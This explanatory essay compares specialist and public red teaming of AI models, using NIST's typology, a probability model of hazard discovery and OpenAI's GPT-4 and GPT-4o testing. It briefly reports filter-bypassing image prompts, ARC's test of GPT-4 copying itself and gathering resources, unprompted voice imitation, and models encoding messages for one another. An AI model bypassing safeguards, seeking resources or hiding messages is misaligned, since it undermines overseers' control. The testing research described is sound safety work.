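# Specialists or the public: who should search AI systems for severe hazards

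## Red teaming, and the two ways of choosing testers

In artificial intelligence, red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system behave harmfully, so that its developers can fix the faults. Most of it today tests large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the image and voice systems that companies build alongside them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. American planners at the RAND Corporation kept the colours in their Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set "red teams" to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. AI developers took the phrase from computer security. According to *Red Teaming in the Public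 Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), companies were forming internal red teams for generative models at about the time outsiders began probing the same models in public.

The Biden administration officially defined red teaming in its October 2023 executive order on AI as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The drafters added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often do this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the opening sentence in its glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* but dropped the part about dedicated teams. Neither definition specifies who should do the testing. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether regulators could base requirements on red teaming, or whether it was "a vague practice better suited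 to rallying than to rule-making". Because the term is vague, a developer who announces that it red-teamed a model may mean that thirty biologists spent a month on it, or that visitors to a conference had an hour each.

### A test from start to finish

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public pilot, backed by NIST in autumn 2024, that included the harmless task of making a film and television assistant reveal spoilers. In an invented example of such an exercise, a tester called Ana checks whether the assistant will give away an ending to somebody who never asks for it. She asks how a certain thriller ends, and the assistant declines. She then asks which of the cast return for the sequel. The assistant lists four actors and adds that the detective does not return, because his partner shoots him in the last scene.

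*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says a tester's report commonly contains the prompt and output, or the whole conversation; the category of the finding; a risk level on a fixed scale, such as low, medium or high; and notes on how the tester chose that level. In her report, Ana pastes in both exchanges, files them under spoilers, marks the risk low, and notes that the assistant refused the direct question and failed on the indirect one.

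The developer's staff then ask whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. In this case one does; otherwise they would have had to write one or accept the answer. They adjust the assistant so that it checks replies about sequels for plot details, and they try Ana's question again. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend using the testers' prompts as seeds for an automatic evaluation. Ana's question about one thriller becomes several hundred questions about other films, which the developer can run on every later version. OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL-E 3. It had GPT-4, its language model at the time, write variations on the testers' prompts. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or adequately rewrote any request that broke the rules before an image appeared.

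Anyone who has seen the film can tell that Ana's answer is a fault, but far fewer people could tell whether a laboratory protocol is one.

### Severe hazards and hazard categories

A severe hazard is a model behaviour or capability that could contribute to deaths, mass harm or lasting serious injury. The nearest official parallel is "serious risk" in the 2023 executive order on AI, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, quoted in its *Response to NIST RFI* (2024). The order's examples were models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

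The two definitions overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that encourages one distressed user towards suicide is a severe hazard, though the order's drafters, who wrote of national security and national public health, probably did not have it in mind. NIST's definition of an AI incident is much broader and includes damage to property and breaches of intellectual property law. A model that reproduces a copyrighted novel could therefore cause an incident without being a severe hazard. NIST also observes that harm can occur in the aggregate, as with systemic discrimination, as well as acutely to one individual. "Mass harm" should include such aggregate harm. For example, medical advice that is slightly worse for speakers of one dialect can injure a great many people even if no single conversation looks alarming.

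A hazard category is a kind of harm, as opposed to one example of it. Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that converses in speech, found a new category when the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues connect the fault with fraud and impersonation, and report that OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and to create evaluations that detect when the output strays from the preset voices. A second tester who caught the model imitating a different user would have found one more example. Some discoveries fall in between, as when testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image systems found a type of prompt that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. The harm was already on OpenAI's list, and only the gap in the defences was new.

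Whether specialists or the public do better can depend on whether one counts examples or new categories of harm. Suppose a crowd of five hundred submits two thousand transcripts, all of them insults of a sort the developer already tests for, while six specialists submit nine transcripts showing three kinds of harm that nobody had listed. The crowd has found far more examples, but only the specialists have found new categories. The groups could easily be swapped, since a crowd drawn from many countries may bring up harms that never occurred to a panel of specialists with similar careers. More attempts will generally produce more examples, but whether they produce new categories depends a good deal on who makes them.

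Most research on red teaming emphasises benchmarks and attack success rates, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), for which Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate sets of test prompts. An attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that draw the harmful behaviour. Researchers compute it over an existing collection, such as AdvBench, with 500 adversarial strings, or HarmBench, with roughly 2,400 test cases under headings like violence, hate and self-harm. A harm that falls under none of the headings cannot raise the rate. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and others, who found that language models assigned speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. A collection with no prompts in that dialect would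 have missed this bias.

Their interviews also suggest that the discipline practitioners trained in partly shaped whether they treated red teaming as exploration or as classification. Kennedy and colleagues favor exploration, naming coverage as the primary objective. Coverage is the share of possible hazard categories that an exercise has examined. Nobody has a full list of possible categories, so any coverage figure is an estimate that depends partly on which categories people chose to list.

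### Five kinds of tester

Writers on red teaming usually divide testers into experts and the public, but organisers choose testers on at least five grounds, which are worth distinguishing.

- A specialist has training or professional work in the field where the harm would occur: a virologist for questions about pathogens, say, or a lawyer for legal advice.
- An experience-based tester has lived with the harm in question. Someone whom employers have turned away because of an accent may notice a slight in a model's answer that a linguist passes over.
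- A skilled attacker is good at getting models to misbehave, whatever he or she knows about the subject.
- A paid crowdworker takes on the testing as piecework, typically through a platform. Tech Policy Press' *No Safety Without Standards* names Amazon Mechanical Turk and TaskRabbit as places where companies have recruited.
- A member of the public joins an exercise that anyone, or almost anyone, may enter.

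The labels "specialist", "experience-based tester" and "skilled attacker" describe what a person knows or can do, while "crowdworker" and "member of the public" describe how the person came to take part. One person can therefore fit both kinds of label. Suppose a retired microbiologist with thirty years of laboratory experience signs up from home for an open exercise. She is a specialist, but she is also a lay participant, meaning a tester admitted without any requirement of training in the field, so "lay" and "expert" are not opposites. If she spots a dangerous error in an answer about laboratory safety, the organisers will truthfully credit the find to the public, and a reader may conclude that untrained people can spot such errors. Her expertise is also limited to her field, and she would be a beginner at testing a model for weaknesses in the code it writes.

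Real exercises mix people in this way. The 2024 NIST pilot was open to any US resident aged eighteen or over, and 457 people enrolled. Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran it, also specifically invited AI researchers, cybersecurity professionals, lawyers and policymakers. That October it helped to organise a smaller exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, and chose the testers from the pilot's thirty highest scorers. Everyone on that team had first joined as a member of the public and was then picked for their skill as an attacker. Anyone judging a finished search needs to know who took part and what they knew, which they can't tell from the event's name.

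Majumdar and colleagues match different kinds of experts to different questions. They say technical staff are best placed to look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts can identify conflicts with regulation, and specialists in a field can judge what would happen in the world. Being qualified in one of these areas doesn't guarantee skill in the others. A toxicologist, for example, may know exactly which answer would be dangerous but not how to get a cautious model to give it.

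### NIST's four types

The best-known official typology of red teams is in NIST's generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1 (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024). The profile, released in July 2024, applies NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, to systems that generate text, images and other content. It distinguishes four types of red teaming by who carries it out.

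"General public" red teaming uses ordinary people who are likely to use the model or encounter its outputs. They may have no AI or technical expertise, but they bring their own experience to the task, and organisers may give them instructions and materials. NIST says this type can be more effective with large groups, though it does not say how large. "Expert" red teaming uses specialists in a domain such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity, or in the particular context of the test. A "combination" uses both, and NIST recommends it when an organiser has trouble finding enough specialists. Experts might, for example, modify or verify prompts written by members of the public. In "human / AI" red teaming, a generative model does some of the attacking alongside a human team, who may or may not be specialists. NIST thinks this can cost less than using human testers alone, and that people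 and models may be suited to drawing out different types of harm.

These categories are a useful start, but they blur some of the distinctions above. NIST puts lived experience under "general public", which groups a person recruited because she has faced discrimination with someone who took part out of curiosity. Skilled attackers presumably count as experts, under the phrase about the red-teaming context. Paid crowdworkers have no obvious place, since NIST's general users are people who would expect to use the product, and a crowdworker may never use it again. The combination type is the most interesting for staffing, because in NIST's example the public supplies the prompts and the experts check them. NIST offers it as a remedy for a shortage of specialists, but briefly adds that it may also widen coverage, which would be a reason to bring in the public even where specialists are plentiful.

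NIST does not appear to have revised the typology since. In June 2026 its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that version 1.0 of the parent framework "is being revised", and it listed only the July 2024 version of the generative AI profile. A draft that NIST released in November 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) systems, so a new profile may be hard to find without searching for both "AI" and "SI".

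### How the two practices grew up

Open invitations are at least as old as specialist panels. Twitter held a public bounty for algorithmic bias in 2021. OpenAI began using external red teamers in 2022, with the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2, and recruited specialists again in 2022 and 2023 to test GPT-4 before its release. In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted an exercise open to attendees, which Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. In September OpenAI turned its occasional recruiting of specialists into a standing network, and the executive order followed in October.

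Governments began backing their own open exercises in 2024. NIST's pilot and the CAMLIS event took place that autumn, and late in the year Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge on bias across nine countries and languages. NIST (2025) later published the results of its wider pilot programme, which combined red teaming with field testing and tests of the models alone. Specialist and open testing have thus run side by side for several years, and the same organisations have often used both.

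Anyone testing a model on a limited budget has to choose between specialists and the public, or decide on a mixture. The question is which group is more likely to find hazards that could kill or badly injure people. The answer may differ by hazard. People targeted by discrimination or abuse often recognise it at once, but few people could tell dangerous advice on making a biological weapon from a confident wrong answer. Whether a crowd adds anything to testing in biology is an open question.

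## What a tester must do to find a severe hazard

Ana, the tester in the invented spoiler exercise, had to think of asking about the sequel, get the bad answer from the assistant, notice that it gave away the ending, and write it up before the developer could fix anything. A tester searching for a severe hazard has to take the same four steps, and if any of them fails, the developer doesn't learn of the hazard.

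Before writing any prompts, the tester must suspect that a model might do a particular harm and set aside part of the session to look for it. Some of these suspicions come from training and experience, and others from the organiser's briefing. If neither the organiser's staff nor the testers think of a harm, nobody writes a prompt for it. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI's own staff generally choose the first areas for testing, because they have seen the early results, and that outside testers then narrow or widen the choice. OpenAI often leaves its instructions open for exploratory work, but for more structured testing it may decide beforehand which subjects to cover and who it assumes might do the harm.

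Getting a model to show a dangerous behaviour (elicitation) depends more on practice with language models than on knowledge of the harm. Seeing that the output is dangerous (recognition) depends mostly on that knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues expect both to become harder, because testers may need more effort to make a robust model misbehave, and people will need to know more to judge how risky an answer is as models reason better in technical fields.

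Testers may fail to report a hazard because they run out of time, doubt their own judgement, or assume that the developer already knows. A specialist whose contract requires written findings will usually report it, but a volunteer who is short of time may not.

### From one tester to many

Multiplying the chances of completing each of the four steps gives *p*, the chance that one tester finds a given hazard. Each chance must be conditional on the tester having completed the earlier steps. For example, the chance of recognition is the chance that a tester who already has the dangerous answer sees the danger in it.

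If *n* testers work independently and each has the same *p*, the chance that they all miss the hazard is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A tester whose chance *p* of finding the hazard is 0.1 misses it nine times in ten. Ten such testers all miss it in about 35% of searches, and fifty all miss it in about one search in two hundred. Adding testers can make up for a low *p*, unless *p* is so low that no organiser could recruit enough people. When the number of testers *n* times *p* is far below 1, the chance that anyone finds the hazard is almost exactly *n* times *p*, so a crowd of 2,000, each with a one in 200,000 chance, will find it about once in a hundred searches.

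### Two worked cases

The figures in the table are invented only to show how the arithmetic works. In the social harm example, a chatbot advises a woman to work harder at regaining the trust of a partner who controls her money and reads her messages, and the specialists are counsellors who work with abused women. In the biological hazard example, the model correctly answers a technical question about a dangerous pathogen when it should have withheld the answer, and the specialists are microbiologists.

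| Hazard and testers | Thinks to look | Elicits | Recognises | Reports | *p* for one tester | Testers | Chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social harm, lay | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 500 | over 99.9% |
| Social harm, specialist | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.144 | 10 | 79% |
| Biological, lay | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.000005 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Biological, specialist | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 10 | 68% |
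| Biological, lay, with specialists reading every transcript | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.0016 | 2,000 | 96% |
| The same, if lay people are ten times less likely to think of looking | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.00016 | 2,000 | 27% |

For the social harm, a counsellor is nearly five times as likely as a lay participant to find the fault. The crowd is still more likely to find it than the ten counsellors, because it has fifty times as many people. About 51 lay participants would do as well as the ten counsellors. A 99% chance of finding the fault would require 30 counsellors or 152 members of the public, so the choice depends mostly on price and convenience.

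The same reasoning fails for the biological hazard, where it would take about 229,000 lay participants to match ten microbiologists. Of the 2,000 participants, twenty think of looking and about four get the model to give the dangerous answer. But each of those four has only one chance in 200 of noticing anything wrong, because a dangerous paragraph of laboratory vocabulary looks much like a harmless or mistaken one. Making the crowd better at attacking the model would hardly help. Even if every participant who tried got the answer, the chance of a find would rise only from 1% to about 5%.

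Specialists are weakest at elicitation, where their value in the table is 0.3. If each microbiologist worked with a skilled attacker, and this doubled the value to 0.6, ten pairs would reach 91%.

A *p* of 0.000005 also applies to a crowd with no specialists. An open exercise might attract a few, such as a retired microbiologist. With four such people among the 2,000, the chance of finding the hazard rises from 1% to about 37%, and nearly all of the increase comes from those four.

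In the fifth row, specialists read all the transcripts, whether or not the participant flagged anything. The crowd's poor recognition and patchy reporting then no longer matter, because the specialists already have the text. The chance of finding a hazard rises to 96%, higher than when the ten specialists test the model themselves, but the reading takes a good deal of time.

That result depends heavily on the first column. If one lay participant in a thousand thinks of looking, instead of one in a hundred, the expected number of dangerous transcripts falls from four to 0.4, and in about two searches out of three the specialists would have nothing to find. The organiser could get more people to look by putting the topic in the briefing, but then the crowd can only supply more examples of a hazard category the organiser had already thought of.

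### When testers miss the same things

The formula assumes that testers' misses are independent, which is often false. Microbiologists who trained in similar departments have read the same literature and tend to worry about the same organisms. In the extreme case, the ten specialists always think alike about where to look, so either all of them consider this hazard or none does. The chance that they consider it is still 0.5. If they do, each has a 0.216 chance of completing the other three steps, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. The overall chance is half of that, 46% instead of 68%, and recruiting more people like them could not raise it above 50%.

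A crowd can share a blind spot too, usually because everyone received the same instructions. Suppose the briefing determines what all 500 participants look at in the social case, and there is a 30% chance that it leads them to the controlling partner. The chance of finding the hazard then drops from the near certainty in the table to 30%, and 500 people do no better than 100 would. Real groups presumably fall somewhere between full independence and these extremes.

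The specialists who read transcripts are no more independent of one another than the testers are. The 96% figure assumes that each of the roughly four dangerous transcripts gives a separate chance to recognize the danger. If one specialist reads them all, and a reader who misses the danger in one will miss it in the rest, the figure falls to about 79%. Adding a second reader from a different laboratory would raise it somewhat.

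Software companies face a similar problem when they run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs (2021)* argues that outside hunters add relatively little if they work like the company's own testers and find similar flaws. It also cites theoretical work by Brady and others on why parallel testing by different teams can be efficient, since the teams probably try different things and draw on different expertise. In a survey of 25 people, Votipka and others found important differences in how internal testers and outside hunters look for flaws.

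The ten like-minded microbiologists had a 46% chance between them of finding the hazard. Hiring an eleventh with the same training would raise it to 47%, while hiring someone who works independently of them and has the same individual chance, 0.108, would raise it to 51%. An independent newcomer with an individual chance of only 0.05 would still raise it to 48%, so in this case the weaker tester would add more than the eleventh microbiologist.

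### Whether a diverse group beats an able one

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants, all reasonably capable, and can hire either the twenty highest scorers or twenty people picked at random. They give conditions under which the random twenty do better, and sum up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

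Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the conditions. Four possible solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, have values of ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Petra can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but gets stuck at *b*. Quentin can only improve *b* to *c*, and Rosa can only improve *a* to *b*. Averaged over the four starting points, Petra finishes at 0.75 and the others at about 0.69, so she is the most able. But if the work starts at *a*, any number of copies of Petra will stop at *b*, while Petra and Quentin together can go from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*.

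The general theorem has four main conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool would move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average than all the others.

Hong and Page draw solvers from the pool at random, and can draw the same solver more than once. A large enough random group will contain every kind of solver, so it always reaches the best solution. A group made up of only the top performers from a very large draw will all be copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck, so the random group does better.

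They also ran a simulation in which 2,000 positions in a ring each had a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver had three step lengths, moved forward whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. With step lengths of up to 12, a team of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 over fifty trials, and a team of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. With step lengths of up to 20, the gap widened, and the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. With teams of twenty and step lengths of up to 12, the gap was less than one point.

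The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected to nearly all of this in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because solvers can move back and forth between two solutions of equal value, which satisfies the third condition without improving anything. Ruling out ties fixes the error, but she considers the corrected theorem trivial, since the whole pool will obviously outperform many copies of one member. She illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, but the best fifty of 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be the same one. An employer can't hire the same applicant fifty times, so she concludes that the theorem has nothing to do with hiring.

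Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed its cause. She assembled groups of ten with the highest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, and each did worse than the median of 200 random groups. If diversity had caused the result, those groups should have done best. She attributes the result to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

According to Romaniega, others have defended Hong and Page, mainly on the simulation. In his own version of the theorem, which drops the copies, ability outweighs diversity, though he still counts diversity as an important factor. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded more mildly that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

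A hazard search meets some of the theorem's conditions. It meets the second because no tester finds every hazard. It meets the third in the case of the controlling partner, where many people in a crowd could make progress. In the case of the biological hazard, the third condition fails, or nearly fails, unless the pool of testers includes people who understand the subject.

Romaniega also lists a less obvious assumption, that all solvers value solutions in the same way, so anyone who finds an improvement knows it is one. In a hazard search, this means assuming that every tester always recognizes a hazard on finding it, which lay participants in the biological case do not.

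The size of the gap in ability also matters. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. But the hypothetical microbiologist is more than 20,000 times as likely to find the hazard as the hypothetical lay participant, and no amount of variety in a crowd of 2,000 makes up for that.

Hong and Page make a stronger point when they say that a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it. The example of the eleventh microbiologist supports this without relying on copies or any other part of the theorem. This is a reason to recruit specialists with different training, and occasionally to choose a weaker tester over a stronger one, but not to replace specialists in general with a random sample of the public.

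### Nielsen's usability experiment

Research on software design has measured how novices and specialists compare at finding faults. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Jakob Nielsen (1992) asked three groups to inspect the same telephone banking system. They worked from a printed dialogue in which a customer tries to move $1,000 between his own accounts and learns only at the end that he lacks access to the function. The dialogue had sixteen known faults, which Nielsen classed as eight major and eight minor. The novices were computer science students who had taken one programming course and had no formal knowledge of interface design. The second group were usability specialists. The third were usability specialists who also had experience with telephone systems, whom Nielsen calls "double specialists".

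| | 31 novices | 19 usability specialists | 14 double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all faults found by one person | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| Average share of major faults | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| Average share of minor faults | 15% | 36% | 59% |
| Share of people who noticed that the error message comes too late (major) | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Share who noticed the inconsistent use of "press" and "enter" (minor) | 0% | 32% | 57% |

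Nielsen then pooled the fault lists of randomly chosen groups. Two double specialists found 81% of the faults between them, and three found 90%. Three ordinary specialists found 74%. Five novices found 51%, and it took fourteen novices to pass 75%.

The formula needs a separate *p* for each hazard, and an organiser who uses a crowd's average instead will overestimate how much the crowd has covered. At the novices' average of 22%, five of them should find 71% of the faults, but they found only 51%. More than half of the novices spotted each of the three worst faults, but most of the others were spotted by very few, so the fifth novice mainly repeated what the first had found.

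Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a related model to eleven studies and proposed using early results to estimate how many problems remain. The method should work reasonably well for faults that people encounter repeatedly. It gives much less reassurance about a hazard that nobody in the group could recognise, because such a hazard does not appear in the early results. Nielsen could count only faults that somebody had found. His first list lacked six of the sixteen faults, which he added after reading the other evaluators' lists.

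The double specialists' lead over the ordinary specialists came largely from five faults, all connected with using a telephone. One was that the menu gave the number before the option, so callers had to remember the number before they knew whether they wanted it. While 71% of the double specialists noticed this fault, only 11% of the ordinary ones did. Nielsen attributes the difference to experience with that kind of system, not to greater skill at usability in general. Experience may help AI testers in a similar way. A microbiologist who has spent months using language models may notice things that an equally good colleague without that experience would miss.

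The evaluators in Nielsen's experiment all had the same printed page, so they did not have to elicit any faults. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about finding a hazard in a live model, and better evidence about how well specialists read transcripts. Even for that task, it probably overstates their performance, because the page contained sixteen faults in eleven short statements, whereas a reader of red-teaming transcripts may go through hundreds of harmless ones before reaching a dangerous one.

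None of the 31 novices noticed the inconsistent wording, but a larger group might have. If one novice in a hundred could see it, a group of 31 would still miss it about three times in four, while a group of 500 would almost certainly catch it.

The analogy fails most clearly on severity. Nielsen's evaluators found major faults more readily than minor ones, because a major fault was defined as one likely to confuse users seriously, and the novices were much like ordinary users. An abused woman or her friends may likewise quickly see what is wrong with the chatbot's advice. But a dangerous answer about a pathogen does not confuse its readers, who may be pleased with how clear it is.

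## Recruiting specialists: the GPT-4 red team and OpenAI's network

Recognising a dangerous answer can take training, which is one reason OpenAI recruited outside specialists to test GPT-4. The company began approaching researchers and industry professionals in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and had recruited more than fifty by its release in March 2023. Most of what is known about their work comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which the company also appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A system card is a report that a developer publishes at a model's release, describing its tests and risks.

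The testers came mainly from thirteen fields: fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety (dealing with abuse on a company's platforms), disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier models had shown risks there and users increasingly wanted to use language models in them. Both criteria were based on past evidence, so the search for unfamiliar risks depended heavily on the testers' own ideas.

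In *OpenAI's red team*, a *Financial Times* article, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. They included a professor of chemical engineering, a Nairobi lawyer, a doctoral student who studied online hate speech, a community college teacher who tested for effects on learning, and the co-founder of a video-editing company. Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, fifty testers working those hours would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000 in fees.

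Fifty people across thirteen fields averages about four per field. In the invented biological example, four microbiologists had only about a 37% chance of finding the hazard.

The testers used several versions of the model. One, which OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, had been trained to follow instructions but had few safety measures. Others were earlier versions of the released model, with safety measures still in development. The specialists found the base model, which has had no such training and only continues the text it receives, hard to use effectively, and their knowledge of chemistry or law helped little. OpenAI therefore did not build its analysis around it. Most of the risks that OpenAI describes are those of GPT-4-early, so they show what the model could do with few restraints and usually overstate what a member of the public could get from ChatGPT.

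### What the testers reported about weapons

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could give useful information to people seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. Testers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was that the model could produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that non-experts could understand. The company thought this would most help individuals and groups without scientific training.

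The testers also found that many answers were too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions, or contained errors that would have delayed an attacker. Longer answers were more likely to be inaccurate, and the inaccurate ones often sounded persuasive. An untrained tester might well have reported those as dangerous.

OpenAI did not publish the number of questions, how many people took part in the comparison, or how they measured the time. It said the testers had assessed the model's capabilities and had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use it to develop such a weapon. Gaulkin (2023) reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that there had been no rigorous comparison of speed.

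The search-engine comparison was an early attempt to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with other available means. Specialists carried it out, but OpenAI's conclusion was about people without training. A specialist may gain less than a novice, because she already knows where to look, or more, because she can discard the wrong answers. To learn what a novice gains, researchers have to watch novices attempt the task.

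Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was one of the testers who looked at national security. She spent about ten hours on the model, mostly on a version without safety training, and told Gaulkin, "I didn't think it was that scary." She said that malicious people exist anyway and that GPT-4 was one more tool for them. Two weeks later, Murgia quoted her expressing surprise at how detailed the model's instructions were when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. The two opinions are compatible, but the articles give rather different impressions of what she found.

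Gaulkin also asked two outsiders about OpenAI's published account. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks said the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps between acquiring materials and having a usable weapon. John Burden of the University of Cambridge doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for an attacker, though the time saved worried him.

Andrew White, the professor of chemical engineering, told Murgia that he had connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and that it had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. Murgia described the compound as an entirely new nerve agent. OpenAI, however, reported that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances.

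The two accounts may concern different tests, since OpenAI's statement was about the model in general and White had given it extra tools. OpenAI separately describes an unnamed tester, quite possibly White, who connected GPT-4 to similar tools and had it look for purchasable alternatives to a harmless leukaemia drug. OpenAI warned that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. "Suggest" is also a weaker word than "engineer", and Murgia does not report that anyone made or tested the compound. The episode is good evidence that a chemist will think of a test that few lay people would, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the result was.

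A tester's status as a specialist may even have affected one result. When the unnamed tester ordered a chemical, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address. The order went through, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether this was because the supplier knew the buyer was a university researcher. Finding out would have required an order from someone without an affiliation.

One of the testers was a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which OpenAI asked to examine whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money and other resources without human help. ARC found it ineffective at this. But ARC had access only to earlier, somewhat weaker versions of the model, and could not fine-tune them, meaning train them further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could take in more text at once and solved some problems better, and that both improvements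 were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

### The Red Teaming Network

OpenAI had recruited the GPT-4 testers for a single model. In September 2023 it invited specialists to join a standing Red Teaming Network, whose members it could call on at various stages of developing a model or product. Anyone could apply, but OpenAI chose the members, so the testing was not open to everyone.

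The announcement listed 26 fields of interest, including biology, chemistry, child safety, finance, linguistics, persuasion and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). Applicants did not need experience with AI. OpenAI wanted people with expertise or experience in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for people from different countries and traditionally underrepresented groups, and people fluent in more than one language.

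Members could commit as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI did not promise to involve every member in testing every model, and said it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. It paid members for project work but did not state a rate. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and their work could stay confidential indefinitely, but they could still publish their own research. OpenAI said it had often published red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts.

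A tester who works five hours a year has little time to learn how to get a cautious model to misbehave. Network members could discuss general red-teaming practices with one another between campaigns, which might help.

Applications to the network closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI said it aimed to notify applicants by the end of the year and might open another round "in the near future", but in 2026 its page still showed applications as closed. OpenAI probably drew many of the testers of GPT-4o, released in 2024, from the network, though it did not say so. The testers reported expertise in 26 fields, which OpenAI listed in the same order as in the network's announcement.

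### From choosing testers to writing tests

Ahmad and colleagues describe the four-step procedure OpenAI had settled on by November 2024: choosing the testers, deciding which versions of the model they will use, giving them instructions and tools, and turning their findings into tests the developer can repeat. OpenAI's testing of the speech model GPT-4o illustrates these steps.

OpenAI chooses testers after deciding what could go wrong, for whom, and who or what would cause it. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3 it wanted testers who knew about misleading images and biased representation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) records more than 100 testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. That range suited a product that listens and talks, because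 accents and languages could affect how well it worked.

The choice of version involves a trade-off at every stage of development, which Ahmad and colleagues describe roughly as follows.

| Version | What testers can learn from it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safety measures | What the model can do early on | Harder to use, and unlike the eventual product |
| Before release, with some safety measures | Whether the model refuses when it should | Still unlike the eventual product |
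| Before release, with safety measures on the model and the system around it | Whether outside filters work too | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that users will face |
| After release | How everything works together for real users | Users already have it |

OpenAI took the GPT-4o testers through most of this sequence between March and late June 2024. Ten people started with an unfinished model that handled only single exchanges. Thirty then tested a version with early safety measures, 65 tested later versions, and 65 tested near-final ones in live conversation through the iPhone app. These figures add up to 170, so some people presumably took part in more than one phase.

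In the third step, the tools matter as well as the instructions. An API lets testers send prompts in bulk, and the ordinary product shows them what users will see. A specialised feedback platform can show several answers side by side with set questions about each, which makes it easier to compare many answers than in an app that shows one at a time.

Only the fourth step can continue after the testers' contracts end. For example, GPT-4 testers found that the model could encode and decode text, and OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could encrypt a message that another could read.

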